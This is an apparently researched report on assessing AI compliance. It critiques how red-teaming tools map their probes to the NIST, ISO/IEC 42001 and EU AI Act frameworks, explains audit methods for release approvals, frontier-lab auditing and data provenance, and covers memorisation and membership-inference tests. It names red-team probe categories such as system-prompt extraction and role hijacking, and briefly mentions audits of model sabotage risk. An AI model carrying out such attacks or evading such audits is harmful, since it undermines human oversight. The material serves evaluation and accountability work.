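| Measure | Requirement in the framework | Description in the preset | Probes | Would a breach change the result? |
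|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Choose metrics; list unmeasured risks | Choose metrics | Excessive agency, misinformation | No |
| 1.2 | Review metrics and controls | Similar | Excessive agency, misinformation | No |
| 1.3 | Involve independent assessors | Missing | None | No |
| 2.1 | Document test sets and tools | Similar | Personal data | No |
| 2.2 | Protect and properly select human subjects | Similar | Personal data | No |
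| 2.3 | Show performance in realistic conditions | Similar | Excessive agency | Weakly |
| 2.4 | Monitor the system in use | Evaluate safety regularly | Excessive agency, misinformation | No |
| 2.5 | Show validity and reliability | Similar | Excessive agency | Weakly |
| 2.6 | Evaluate and show safety | Evaluate potential for misuse | Weapons, unsafe practices | Often |
| 2.7 | Evaluate security and resilience | Similar | Cybercrime, malicious commands | Often |
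| 2.8 | Examine transparency and accountability risks | Evaluate privacy practices | Access control | No |
| 2.9 | Explain and validate the model | Assess "risk values" | Excessive agency | No |
| 2.10 | Examine privacy risk | Similar | Personal data | Often |
| 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias | Similar | Harassment, hate speech, insults | Weakly |
| 2.12 | Assess environmental impact | Similar | None | No |
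| 2.13 | Evaluate the tests and metrics themselves | Assess transparency methods | Excessive agency | No |
| 3.1 | Track risks over time | Similar | Excessive agency, misinformation | No |
| 3.2 | Consider how to track hard-to-measure risks | Similar | Excessive agency, misinformation | No |
| 3.3 | Handle complaints and appeals | Handle complaints | Excessive agency, misinformation | No |
| 4.1 | Connect measurement to the deployment context | Handle complaints | Excessive agency, misinformation | No |
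| 4.2 | Use expert input on results | Identify improvements and declines | Excessive agency, misinformation | No |
| 4.3 | Identify improvements and declines | Connect them to business value | Excessive agency, misinformation | No |

Promptfoo does not publish a percentage, but its mapping implies one:

claimed coverage = subcategories with probes ÷ all subcategories = 20 ÷ 72 = 28%

strict coverage = subcategories where a breach often changes the result ÷ all subcategories = 3 ÷ 72 = 4%

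Counting the three weak cases raises the strict figure to 6 ÷ 72, or 8%. All of these are proxies. Changing the total has a larger effect, because the same 20 labels are 91% of the Measure function and 95% of the items on Promptfoo's list. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these figures.

The strict figure is low mainly because red teaming of any kind is a good proxy for only about four subcategories. The preset already reaches three of them, and adding the bias plugins would let it reach the fourth, fairness.

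Promptfoo also acknowledges some of its limits, naming three measures that need other processes: environmental impact (2.12), feedback from the people affected (3.3), and business value, which it lists as 4.3. It recommends working across all four functions and combining red teaming with governance, documentation and manual review, which makes clear that a scan alone does not establish compliance.

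Two of the three measures the page names, 3.3 and 4.3, still have plugins, so a report can show a result for them. Without those two, claimed coverage falls to 18 of 72, or 25%. The page also describes the full preset as testing a system against "all NIST AI RMF measurement criteria", which contradicts its own list of limits.

### Seven risk domains and 38 controls

Promptfoo makes a larger claim for ISO/IEC 42001 than for NIST. It describes the standard as covering "seven key risk domains" and offers to test all of them to provide "a comprehensive assessment of your AI management system's compliance". Its page on the standard has no list of limits like the one for NIST.

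None of these domains corresponds to any of the nine control groups in Annex A. Their names resemble some of the objectives that the standard suggests in Annex C, but that annex is only guidance.

For each domain, it is easy to find a breach of the standard that the probes would miss:

| Domain | What the probes look for | A breach that would not change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability and human oversight | Overstepping authority, overreliance, hijacking of the system's role | Nobody is responsible for the assistant (A.3.2) |
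| Fairness | Bias by age, disability, gender and race; hate speech | The company has no process for assessing impacts (A.5.2) |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal data | Nobody recorded where the CVs came from (A.7.5) |
| Robustness | Hidden characters, extraction of the system's instructions | The company never defined what counts as a pass (A.6.2.4) |
| Security | Malicious commands, forged server requests, debugging access | No contract settles which supplier fixes a fault (A.10.2) |
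| Safety | Help with weapons, violent crime, child exploitation and cybercrime | The company has no plan for telling users about incidents (A.8.4) |
| Transparency | Misinformation, invented facts, impersonation, unsupported claims, politics, religion | Users get no documentation (A.8.2) |

Promptfoo's accountability label is the most misleading. ISMS.online's *Understanding ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.3* describes the main aim of the A.3 controls as establishing accountability within an organisation. Promptfoo's probes test the assistant instead. The overreliance probe is meant to ensure that users do not trust the output blindly, but no users take part in the run, so it can only measure how the assistant answers. The results are useful, and "model behaviour" would be an accurate label for them.

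Promptfoo's preset covers all seven domains, or 100%, but Promptfoo chose those domains. Promptfoo claims no figure for coverage by control, because the preset does not link its probes to control numbers. On a strict count, the preset covers 1 of 38 controls, or 3%. That control is A.9.4, on keeping to the intended use, and an attempt to hijack the assistant's role is a fair proxy for it.

A generous reader could also count A.5.4, because a bias test gives some evidence of the impact on groups, and A.6.2.5, if the company requires a clean scan before each release. That would bring the total to 3 of 38 controls, or 8%. None of the probes covers the mandatory clauses, such as those on leadership and internal audit.

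Promptfoo's claim about European law is narrower and easier to defend. *Leveraging Promptfoo for EU AI Act Compliance*, a company blog post by Sauter from before the Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, offers the tool for testing for behaviour that Article 5 bans and for testing accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This clearly leaves out data governance, human oversight and quality management.

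Some of the suggested probes fit Article 5 poorly. The article bans practices such as social scoring, but the probes include prompts about violent crime and chemical weapons. However, Sauter also shows how to write a custom rule that fails a system if it gives its users a social score.

### Dreadnode's progress bars

Dreadnode sells a red-teaming platform that shows coverage of each framework as a progress bar. According to Dreadnode's *Compliance*, the bar shows what percentage of the framework's categories a set of attacks has tested. For the NIST framework, it lists only the four functions as categories, so one attack labeled "Measure" would fill 25% of the bar, and one label for each of the other three functions would complete it.

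Each type of attack has a fixed set of framework labels, which the software applies to every finding the attack produces. For example, an attack that extracts a system's hidden instructions gets the label "Measure" whether or not the company has done any measurement.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes the same platform and uses a more precise label. It reports a run of 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model, and the only NIST label it gives is Measure 2.7. That is one of the framework's 72 subcategories, or 1.4%, for a run that would fill a quarter of the bar. The paper describes 2.7 as "measuring AI risk", although it covers security and resilience. One attack got the model to write a job description in gendered language, which would fit 2.11, on fairness, much better.

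The totals for other frameworks need checking too. Dreadnode's example shows 17% coverage, or one category in six, for the OWASP LLM Top 10, a list of security risks for applications built on language models. The list has ten categories, so the figure should be 10%. The six are probably the categories that the platform can label, because Dheekonda and colleagues name six. If so, the coverage figure could reach 100% with four of the ten risks untested.

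Dreadnode suggests using the results in go/no-go decisions, and treats low coverage or a high rate of successful attacks as a sign that a model is not ready. Those are sensible reasons to stop a release, but a full coverage bar is a much weaker reason to approve one. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that no fixed catalogue of attacks can provide complete coverage.

### A pass for something that is not a requirement

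Another tool, DTX, reduces each framework to one percentage and a list of passes and fails. Its user guide, *AI Compliance & Risk Frameworks*, is for security leaders and people without a technical background, who are less likely to look up the probes behind a label.

The guide gives the scope of the NIST framework as "23 Measures" across the four functions. The framework has 72 subcategories, 22 of them in Measure. The guide's own table lists 21 and has probes for 20. Its mapping is almost the same as Promptfoo's. Both omit Measure 1.3 and use excessive agency for 13 labels. The two mappings probably share an origin, so their agreement is not independent evidence that either is right.

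In a sample report, the tool gives an overall risk of 78%, a pass for Measure 1.1 and a fail for Measure 2.4, although the guide's table lists identical probes for both measures. The sample may be invented, or the tool may have generated different prompts for each measure. Either way, the difference would not show how the company chooses metrics or monitors its system. A high score means high risk, but a hurried manager could mistake the 78% for 78% compliance.

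For the EU AI Act, *AI Compliance & Risk Frameworks* lists 14 "controls". Six are labelled Article 5, which covers banned practices, and eight are areas of use from Annex III, such as education and employment. One of the six, remote biometric identification after the event, is mislabelled because the Act treats it as a high-risk use and does not ban it. None of the 14 comes from Articles 8 to 17, which set out the duties of a high-risk system's provider.

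The recruitment assistant could therefore pass "Employment" by not impersonating anyone, not revealing personal data and not encouraging overreliance. But Annex III lists high-risk uses and contains no requirements to pass. An assistant that ranks job applicants is on that list whatever its test results, and the company would still have to meet all the provider's duties.

The label for social scoring has a similar fault. Its probes test for misinformation and overreliance, so a system that scored citizens accurately and warned them not to rely on the score could pass even though it would be illegal.

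### A model coverage statement

Some publishers state the limits of their mappings more clearly. ConstantX's *NIST AI RMF (AI 100-1)* describes a testing service that works mainly within Measure and contributes to three subcategories of Map. The document marks Govern "Not in scope".

Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, compares the NIST framework with a separate set of controls for companies that adopt AI. The page reports that the controls meet 47 of the 72 items directly and 25 in part. It also gives the date, discloses that AI helped draft the mapping and the author reviewed it, and rates confidence as high for 62 items and medium for ten. This is a good format for any mapping. However, the resulting 100% is not comparable with the figures for testing tools, because it means a company would meet every requirement at least partly if it carried out the controls, and nobody has tested whether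 a given company does.

The most useful rule comes from *AI security testing*, a guide from the open security community OWASP AI Exchange, which recommends setting minimum coverage before testing an AI agent, including which parts to test and how deeply. It also says: "Report untested threat categories explicitly; coverage gaps are findings." The advice is about attacks, but it works equally well for a framework's requirements. Deciding in advance what must be covered prevents a company from quietly leaving out the requirements it did not test.

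OWASP AI Exchange also recommends testing with the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as in live use, and reporting how often an attack succeeds instead of a single pass or fail. A coverage statement for the recruitment assistant could follow all of this advice:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Recruitment assistant, version 4.1, with the instructions, filters and database access that customers have |
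| Framework and total | NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0, all 72 subcategories |
| Method | Automated red teaming with 50 prompts per plugin, including the bias plugins; scripts for the alarm and the stop command; a program that checks records |
| Date and people | 2 November 2026; the security lead wrote the mapping and a colleague from another team reviewed it |
| Tested (2) | Measure 2.4: a planted fault set off an alert in four minutes. Manage 2.4: the stop command halted a ranking |
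| Tested by proxy (4) | Measure 2.6, 2.7 and 2.11: within the company's limits. Measure 2.10: three leaks in 50 attempts (6%), over the limit of 5% |
| Record check only (6) | Govern 2.1 and 2.2; Map 1.1 and 1.5; Measure 1.1 and 2.1: the records exist and have the right form, but nobody checked whether they are true |
| Untested, although software could check at least a record (51) | An annex lists each one, with the reason |
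| Untested, with no software check available (9) | Govern 2.3 and 3.1; Map 1.6; Measure 1.2, 1.3 and 3.2; Manage 1.1, 1.2 and 2.1. For each, the annex states whether a tool is missing or the matter needs human judgment, and names the person who will assess it |

The entries add up to 72, so any omission would be noticeable. Tests cover 2 of the 72, or 3%, and tests and proxies together cover 6, or 8%. Adding the record checks would double the second figure to 17%, which is why the statement lists them separately. Measure 2.10 counts as covered even though the assistant failed the test, because coverage describes what the company tested, not the result.

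The company needs both a list of untested subcategories and the list of unmeasured risks that belongs under Measure 1.1, because a risk such as good candidates never applying does not correspond to any one subcategory.

The company could also publish a shorter version on its website: "Automated tests cover 6 of the 72 subcategories in the NIST framework, 4 of them indirectly. Software checked that records exist for another 6, and 60 are untested." A buyer who sees only a percentage can ask the vendor for the same counts.

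## How to assess organisational accountability

Suppose the recruitment company's head of risk has to approve every new version of the assistant. Software can find the approvals but cannot show whether this person could stop a release. Financial auditors have long tested similar claims, for example that a manager checks every large payment before it leaves the bank, and most of their methods work for AI too.

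The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US. Its standard for auditing a company's financial controls, *AS 2201*, ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they usually produce. From weakest to strongest, they are inquiry, observation, inspection of records and re-performance. A companion PCAOB standard, *AS 1105*, defines each one.

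| Method | What the auditor does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks people who should know | Asks engineers who can stop a release | People may be mistaken or repeat the policy |
| Observation | Watches staff carry out a procedure | Sits in on a release meeting | It covers one occasion, and people may behave differently when someone is watching |
| Inspection | Examines records | Reads the approval of a past release | Someone may have written the record afterwards |
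| Re-performance | Carries out the control again, independently | Decides whether to approve a past release from the same evidence, then compares the decisions | It takes expertise, and the evidence has to survive |

Under both standards, inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control works. More interviews do not solve the problem, because more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Ten engineers who have read the same policy will probably give the same answer.

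The PCAOB treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, or when the auditor obtains it directly. If the company supplies a list of its releases, the auditor has to test whether the list is accurate and complete. Otherwise the company could leave out every release that skipped approval, and the auditor would see only the approved ones.

Some controls leave no records. The PCAOB gives management's philosophy and operating style as an example, which is close to what NIST expects of executives in Govern 2.3. For these controls, an auditor has to combine interviews with observation and accept a less certain conclusion.

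### Design and operating effectiveness

Auditors assess a control's design separately from its operating effectiveness. For design, they ask whether the control would work if people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as written. For operating effectiveness, they ask whether it worked in practice over a period, and whether the people carrying it out had that authority and competence.

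The recruitment company's approval rule is badly designed if engineers can publish a version without going through the release software. If they can't, but the head of risk approves versions without opening the test results, the rule is well designed but still doesn't work.

Assessments of AI systems can easily stop at the design. For organisational oversight, for example, the activity that Buscemi and colleagues list is to ensure that the mechanisms "are defined and documented".

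A walkthrough is a good way to start on both questions. The auditor follows one transaction from beginning to end, using the same documents and software as the staff, and asks people at each important step what they think the procedure requires. For the recruitment assistant, this would mean following one version from the first code change until it reaches customers. The PCAOB considers a walkthrough ordinarily sufficient for judging design, and it may also be enough for judging operating effectiveness, depending on the risk.

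The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, applied this kind of auditing to AI in its 2021 accountability framework. The framework covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and gives auditors questions and procedures for each practice. This makes it more useful to an assessor than NIST's subcategories, which don't specify a method.

Auditors certifying a company to ISO/IEC 42001 also check documents and practice separately. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, builds on the general certification rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Under those rules, auditors spend the first stage of an initial audit reviewing the company's documents and readiness. In the second stage, they evaluate whether the company has put its management system into practice and whether the system works. They return at least once a year during a three-year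 cycle. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know about it.

A certificate is some evidence that controls operate. But certification auditors work from samples, and the certificate does not show whether they traced a release. A customer who cares about that control should ask to see the part of the audit report that covers it.

### A worked example: who can stop a release

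The recruitment company's head of risk must approve every version before customers get it, and can refuse. The company presents this rule as part of its evidence for Article 17 of the AI Act, control A.3.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's Manage 1.1. None of these prescribes this exact arrangement, so the auditor tests the control the company chose and judges separately whether it is enough.

The auditor begins by requesting documents:

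- the policy, the head of risk's job description and the written grounds for refusing a release;
- the organisation chart, and the terms of any bonus that depends on launch dates;
- the complete release log, including emergency fixes and versions that the company withdrew;
- each approval, with the time recorded by the software;
- the test results sent to the head of risk, and the log showing when someone opened them;
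- minutes and messages about releases that the head of risk delayed or refused, or that someone else pushed through;
- a list of everyone who can publish a version without approval;
- the arrangements for when the head of risk is away.

The auditor should export the release log personally or watch someone do it, then compare it with the deployment history in the cloud account. If the account shows 64 releases and the log shows 61, the auditor should examine the three missing releases first.

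Interviews come next, one person at a time. Questions about particular events work better than questions about the policy, because nobody can answer them by reciting it. The auditor might ask the head of risk:

- Which release in the past year worried you most, and what did you do about it?
- How long did you have to review the latest version?
- What result would make you refuse?
- Who can overrule you, and how would you find out if they did?
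- Has the company ever published a version that you had not approved?

The auditor could ask an engineer what happens if a large customer needs a fix tonight and the head of risk is on a plane. The auditor could also ask the head of sales when a launch last slipped and why. If the head of risk remembers refusing a version in March but the head of sales remembers no delay all year, the auditor has to resolve the contradiction before relying on either account.

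For each past release, the auditor then notes when the tests finished, when the head of risk opened the results, when the approval came and when the first customer received the version. Suppose version 3.8 reached customers at 14:02 and the approval came at 17:30. The control failed for that release, even if the version was harmless.

To find out whether the head of risk can stop a release, the auditor needs a case where the head of risk refused approval, because on-time approvals don't show this. If the records contain a refusal, the auditor checks that the version was not released until the engineers fixed the problem, and looks at how the company treated the head of risk afterwards.

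If the head of risk has never refused a release, the company can run a drill. With the chief executive's permission, an engineer submits a version that clearly breaches a written criterion, using a copy of the release system that no customer can reach. The head of risk does not know it is a drill. The auditor watches whether the head of risk refuses and whether the software then blocks the version. The drill provides fairly strong evidence about the procedure, but it does not reproduce the pressure of a real launch with a large customer waiting.

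Re-performance tests the head of risk's judgment. A qualified assessor receives the evidence for ten past releases, but not the head of risk's decisions, and applies the company's criteria to decide whether to approve each one. If the assessor would have refused a release that the head of risk approved, the two discuss their reasons. Competent people can disagree about a borderline case, so a disagreement is not automatically a failure, but an approval that the head of risk cannot explain is much more worrying.

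Several signs suggest that a control exists only on paper, although each can have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The approval is dated after the launch | It was an emergency fix under a separate rule | Whether the rule existed then, and whether anyone reviewed the fix later |
| The approver has never refused | Engineers fix problems before they ask | Delays, conditions attached to approvals and withdrawn requests |
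| Approvals come within seconds or in batches | The approver read the results earlier | When the approver opened the results |
| Every approval has the same comment | The software fills it in | What the approver remembers about one release |
| The approver reports to the person who wants the launch | The company is small | Whether the approver can go to the board |
| The approver's account is active during their holiday | A deputy used it | Whether the deputy had the authority and the knowledge |

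A record without refusals is more suspicious when more of the releases should have been refused. If one release in ten should have been, a careful approver would approve 40 in a row only 1.5% of the time (0.9^40). If one in a hundred should have been, this would happen 67% of the time (0.99^40). An auditor therefore needs some idea of the releases' quality before drawing a conclusion, which is another reason to re-perform a few decisions.

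### How many releases to check

Suppose that 5% of all releases lack a valid approval. A release chosen at random then has a 95% chance of being valid, and the chance that n such releases are all valid is 0.95^n. The auditor wants a sample large enough that a failure rate of 5% would rarely escape notice, with "rarely" meaning no more than 5% of the time:

0.95^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4

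The auditor therefore checks 59 releases. If none fails, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, because 0.95^59 is about 0.049. At the same confidence level, showing that the rate is below 10% takes 29 releases without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299.

A plan that allows for one failure needs a larger sample, because the auditor has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

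0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

An audit that allows one failure needs a sample of at least 93 releases, while one that allows none needs 59. The auditor should choose between these plans before starting. An auditor who checks 59 releases, finds one failure and only then extends the sample to 93 has given the company two chances to pass. A company with a true failure rate of 5% would then pass about 7.5% of the time, so the real confidence is about 92.5%.

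The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The auditor chooses releases at random from a complete list. PCAOB does not allow auditors to project results from hand-picked items to the rest.
- Failures are independent of one another. If they all happened in August, while the head of risk was on holiday, a random sample would still give a fair estimate for the year but say little about August.
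- The auditor recognises a failure. A forged approval counts as valid if nobody notices the forgery.
- There are many more releases than the auditor checks. With only 100 releases in total, 45 without a failure would be enough to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more at the same confidence.

If a company released 24 versions in a year, the auditor can check them all instead of taking a sample. Software can also compare approval times with launch times for every release, however many there are, which leaves the auditor more time for questions that need judgment. Hand-picked releases are still worth checking. A version released the night before a trade fair is more likely to reveal a problem than a random one, though the auditor cannot tell from it how common the problem is.

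The formula counts a late signature on a harmless fix the same as a refusal that the chief executive ignored, although failures can differ greatly in importance. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations, and notes that it generally takes less evidence to show that a control doesn't work than to show that it does. One ignored refusal could show that the head of risk cannot stop a release, even if the other 58 approvals are in order.

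Tests provide more evidence when they cover a longer period. Auditors should also vary their tests from year to year so that staff cannot predict them. For example, a company that knows the auditor always looks at releases from October may be especially careful that month.

### Audits of companies that build AI models

The largest AI developers make few major release decisions, so an auditor can examine each one closely instead of checking a sample. The harder problem is that much of the evidence is secret and a company may have riskier systems than the one it shows the auditor.

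In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose auditing whole companies, including their models, computing hardware and decision-making. They warn that an accurate audit of one system can still mislead people about the company. For example, the head of safety might control every public release while nobody controls the more powerful model that engineers use internally.

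The proposal has four levels of assurance:

| Level | Duration | Evidence about the organisation | What an audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Organisation chart, written statements, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | At least months | Release checklists, decision records, interviews across several departments | Problems outside the sample, deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
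| 3, high | Several years | Any decision or relevant employee, with major decisions reviewed as they happen | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, the auditor would learn mainly how a company's controls are designed. At the second, the auditor would also assess whether the controls work in practice, and one sample conclusion is that the company followed its release procedure for a particular deployment. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They did not consider the two highest levels feasible in January 2026, and they describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

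Their review of practice up to December 2025 found that most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. The evaluators focused much more on what models could do than on how companies made decisions. One exception was Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest level. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, including METR, so they have some stake in the growth of auditing, but they also know its practical difficulties well.

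*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) makes the narrower proposal that an outside reviewer check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In this document, the developer commits to certain tests and safeguards as its models become more capable. Such a review is easier to carry out because the criteria already exist. But the developer wrote them, so a developer with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with a strict framework.

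Experts also grade companies from the outside. In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. The panel used public information and companies' survey answers, which in an auditor's terms is mostly inspection of published documents plus inquiry. Such an index can show, for example, whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy, but not whether its managers follow it. It is still useful for comparing companies, especially those that allow no audit.

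### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House's accord on AI on 29 September 2026, and on 3 December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gives most of the terms, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them by date. By the end of December 2026, each company is to have an in-house team monitoring the safety of its models, a contract with an outside auditor, and a public plan and timetable for its technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have adopted minimum standards for those controls, and it will try to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

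The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish.

The order of the dates limits what the first audits can show. Companies may hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist, and auditors need standards to audit against. The board committee may also meet on the day the standards come into force, when it can review their design but not how new controls have worked in practice. A report on operating effectiveness would need at least several months of evidence, so an early favourable report should carry little weight.

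The accord also doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

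Industry might fill that gap itself. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a body to test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry regulates itself. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the head of the task force may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Companies know the technology best, but they would also write the standards for their own audits.

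### Independence

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to please that company. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose auditors failed to stop large frauds, as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. A rule that payment must not depend on the audit's result helps only a little, because the auditor may still want to be hired again.

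Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, that people wait before moving between auditors and AI companies, and that firms keep auditing separate from consulting. ISO/IEC 17021-1 has a similar rule for certification bodies, which cannot certify a management system soon after advising on it. In other fields, an audit firm's independence is in doubt if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. That threshold may be too low for frontier AI, where there are only a handful of possible clients. Brundage and colleagues would prefer a system in which the audited company does not pay the auditor directly, but they leave its design to further research.

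Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of the people who understand the technology, since AI experts often hold shares in AI companies or used to work for them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting such people work on a narrow technical part of an audit, provided they disclose their interests and do not lead the audit. This seems a reasonable compromise for testing a model, but it works less well when an auditor has to judge whether their own former boss listens to the safety team.

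An auditor's independence can also fail after the audit, if the company controls what the auditor publishes. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed with the principle. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story, adds that Anthropic acknowledged approving new evaluators' reports, while OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information.

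Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret, but a company that alone decides what counts as secret can also hide bad news. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove proprietary information but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Someone outside the company would have to settle disputes about whether a cut is allowed. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, a regulator, and a shorter version to the public.

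Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. Disclosing those ties, like disclosing financial interests, would let readers judge for themselves.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body like the PCAOB to inspect AI auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Such inspections also have limits. The PCAOB's results for the largest accounting firms improved so sharply between 2024 and 2025 that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) questions whether they are believable.

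### Access

Documents are of limited use to auditors who cannot talk to staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that giving auditors a million documents leaves them as unable to do their work as giving them none. He wants auditors to talk to staff, and thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team.

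Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, with access comparable to that of a company's own risk staff. This would make interviews and observation much easier. Chiodo objects that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticise them. Both points are persuasive, and financial auditing offers a partial answer to Chiodo's objection. In the US, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must hand over to someone else after five years. AI evaluators could rotate more often, but each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems. A letter backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton sets conditions for placing evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

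Voluntary access can also end. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not be able to test the two companies' new models. An auditor who is refused evidence should say so in the audit report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. For instance, if the recruitment company will not release its log, the auditor should report that the company has not shown that its approval rule works.

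### Cost

A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford a million-dollar audit, but even a much cheaper one could be too expensive for a small company. Desai warns that smaller developers may be unable to take part unless expectations match the risk. Automation can reduce part of the cost. A new service from the accounting body AICPA and the AI insurance specialist AIUC combines a conventional examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

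The recruitment company could do much of the work itself. A colleague from another team could collect the documents, interview five people and trace 24 releases in perhaps a week or two. That would satisfy NIST's modest standard of independence (Measure 1.3). Brundage and colleagues do not think internal audits alone are independent enough to convince outsiders, so a customer might want an external auditor to repeat part of the work. That auditor should choose which releases to recheck and get the log directly from the release software.

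## How to assess where data came from

An auditor can check the recruitment company's release log against the company's software, but records about data often begin outside the company. The supplier that sold the company its old CVs may have bought them from an agency, which collected them from applicants years earlier. A full provenance record would show where each CV came from, who handled it, what the applicant agreed to, what licence covers it and how it has changed.

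Asking the assistant will not produce a record of where its data came from. A language model learns patterns from its training text and normally has no index of which document each pattern came from. If an engineer asks where the CVs in its training data came from, the answer may be a line repeated from its instructions or a plausible but invented source.

Testing a model cannot show whether its developer had consent or a licence to use the training data. If two companies train the same model on identical files with identical settings, but only one has permission to use the files, the resulting models will be the same and any test will give both companies the same result. Permission depends on an agreement between people, so evidence of it has to come from outside the model. Technical methods can still help with other parts of the record.

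### Memorisation probes

A memorisation probe gives a model the beginning of a text and checks whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Guldimann and colleagues built one into COMPL-AI, using 1,000 samples from copyrighted books in the Pile, a public text collection that developers have used to train many open models. A similar probe for personal data gives the model some context, such as a person's name, and checks whether it supplies that person's email address.

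A long exact match is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. It does not show how the developer got the text, since a page of a novel could come from a licensed e-book, a pirated copy or a fan site.

Finding no match is much weaker evidence. In 2025, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books, although Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. A developer can also block long quotations with a filter, which improves the test result without changing the training data.

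Guldimann and colleagues use the book probe to assess whether a provider meets its duty under Article 53 of the AI Act to have a copyright policy. A provider with no policy would pass if its model did not reproduce text from the chosen books.

### Tests of whether a text was in the training set

Membership inference tries to detect training texts even if the model cannot recite them. The tester measures how well the model predicts a text, on the theory that it predicts its training texts better than others. One simple method, Zlib, also accounts for how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, so that repetitive text is not mistaken for training text just because it is easy to predict.

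Researchers usually report how well a method detects training data as an AUC, which is the chance that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data, and the best methods averaged 0.68.

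The results depended heavily on the type of text. On the largest model, Zlib scored 0.85 for data from the middle stage of training, which includes curated maths problems. It scored only 0.61 for data from the first stage, when the model learns from huge collections of web pages, code and academic papers.

Unfair comparisons made many earlier results look better than they were. A well-known benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as non-training texts. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learned to tell the old articles from the new ones just by counting words. It caught 94.7% of the training articles and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, without ever querying the model.

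To avoid this, Wang and colleagues took models saved partway through training and compared texts the models had already trained on with texts due later in the same shuffled order. On Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of the six methods they tested did significantly better than guessing. Shi and colleagues tested the same weakness by deliberately mismatching the two groups of texts, which moved some AUCs by as much as 0.42, out of the 0.5 that separates guessing from a perfect score.

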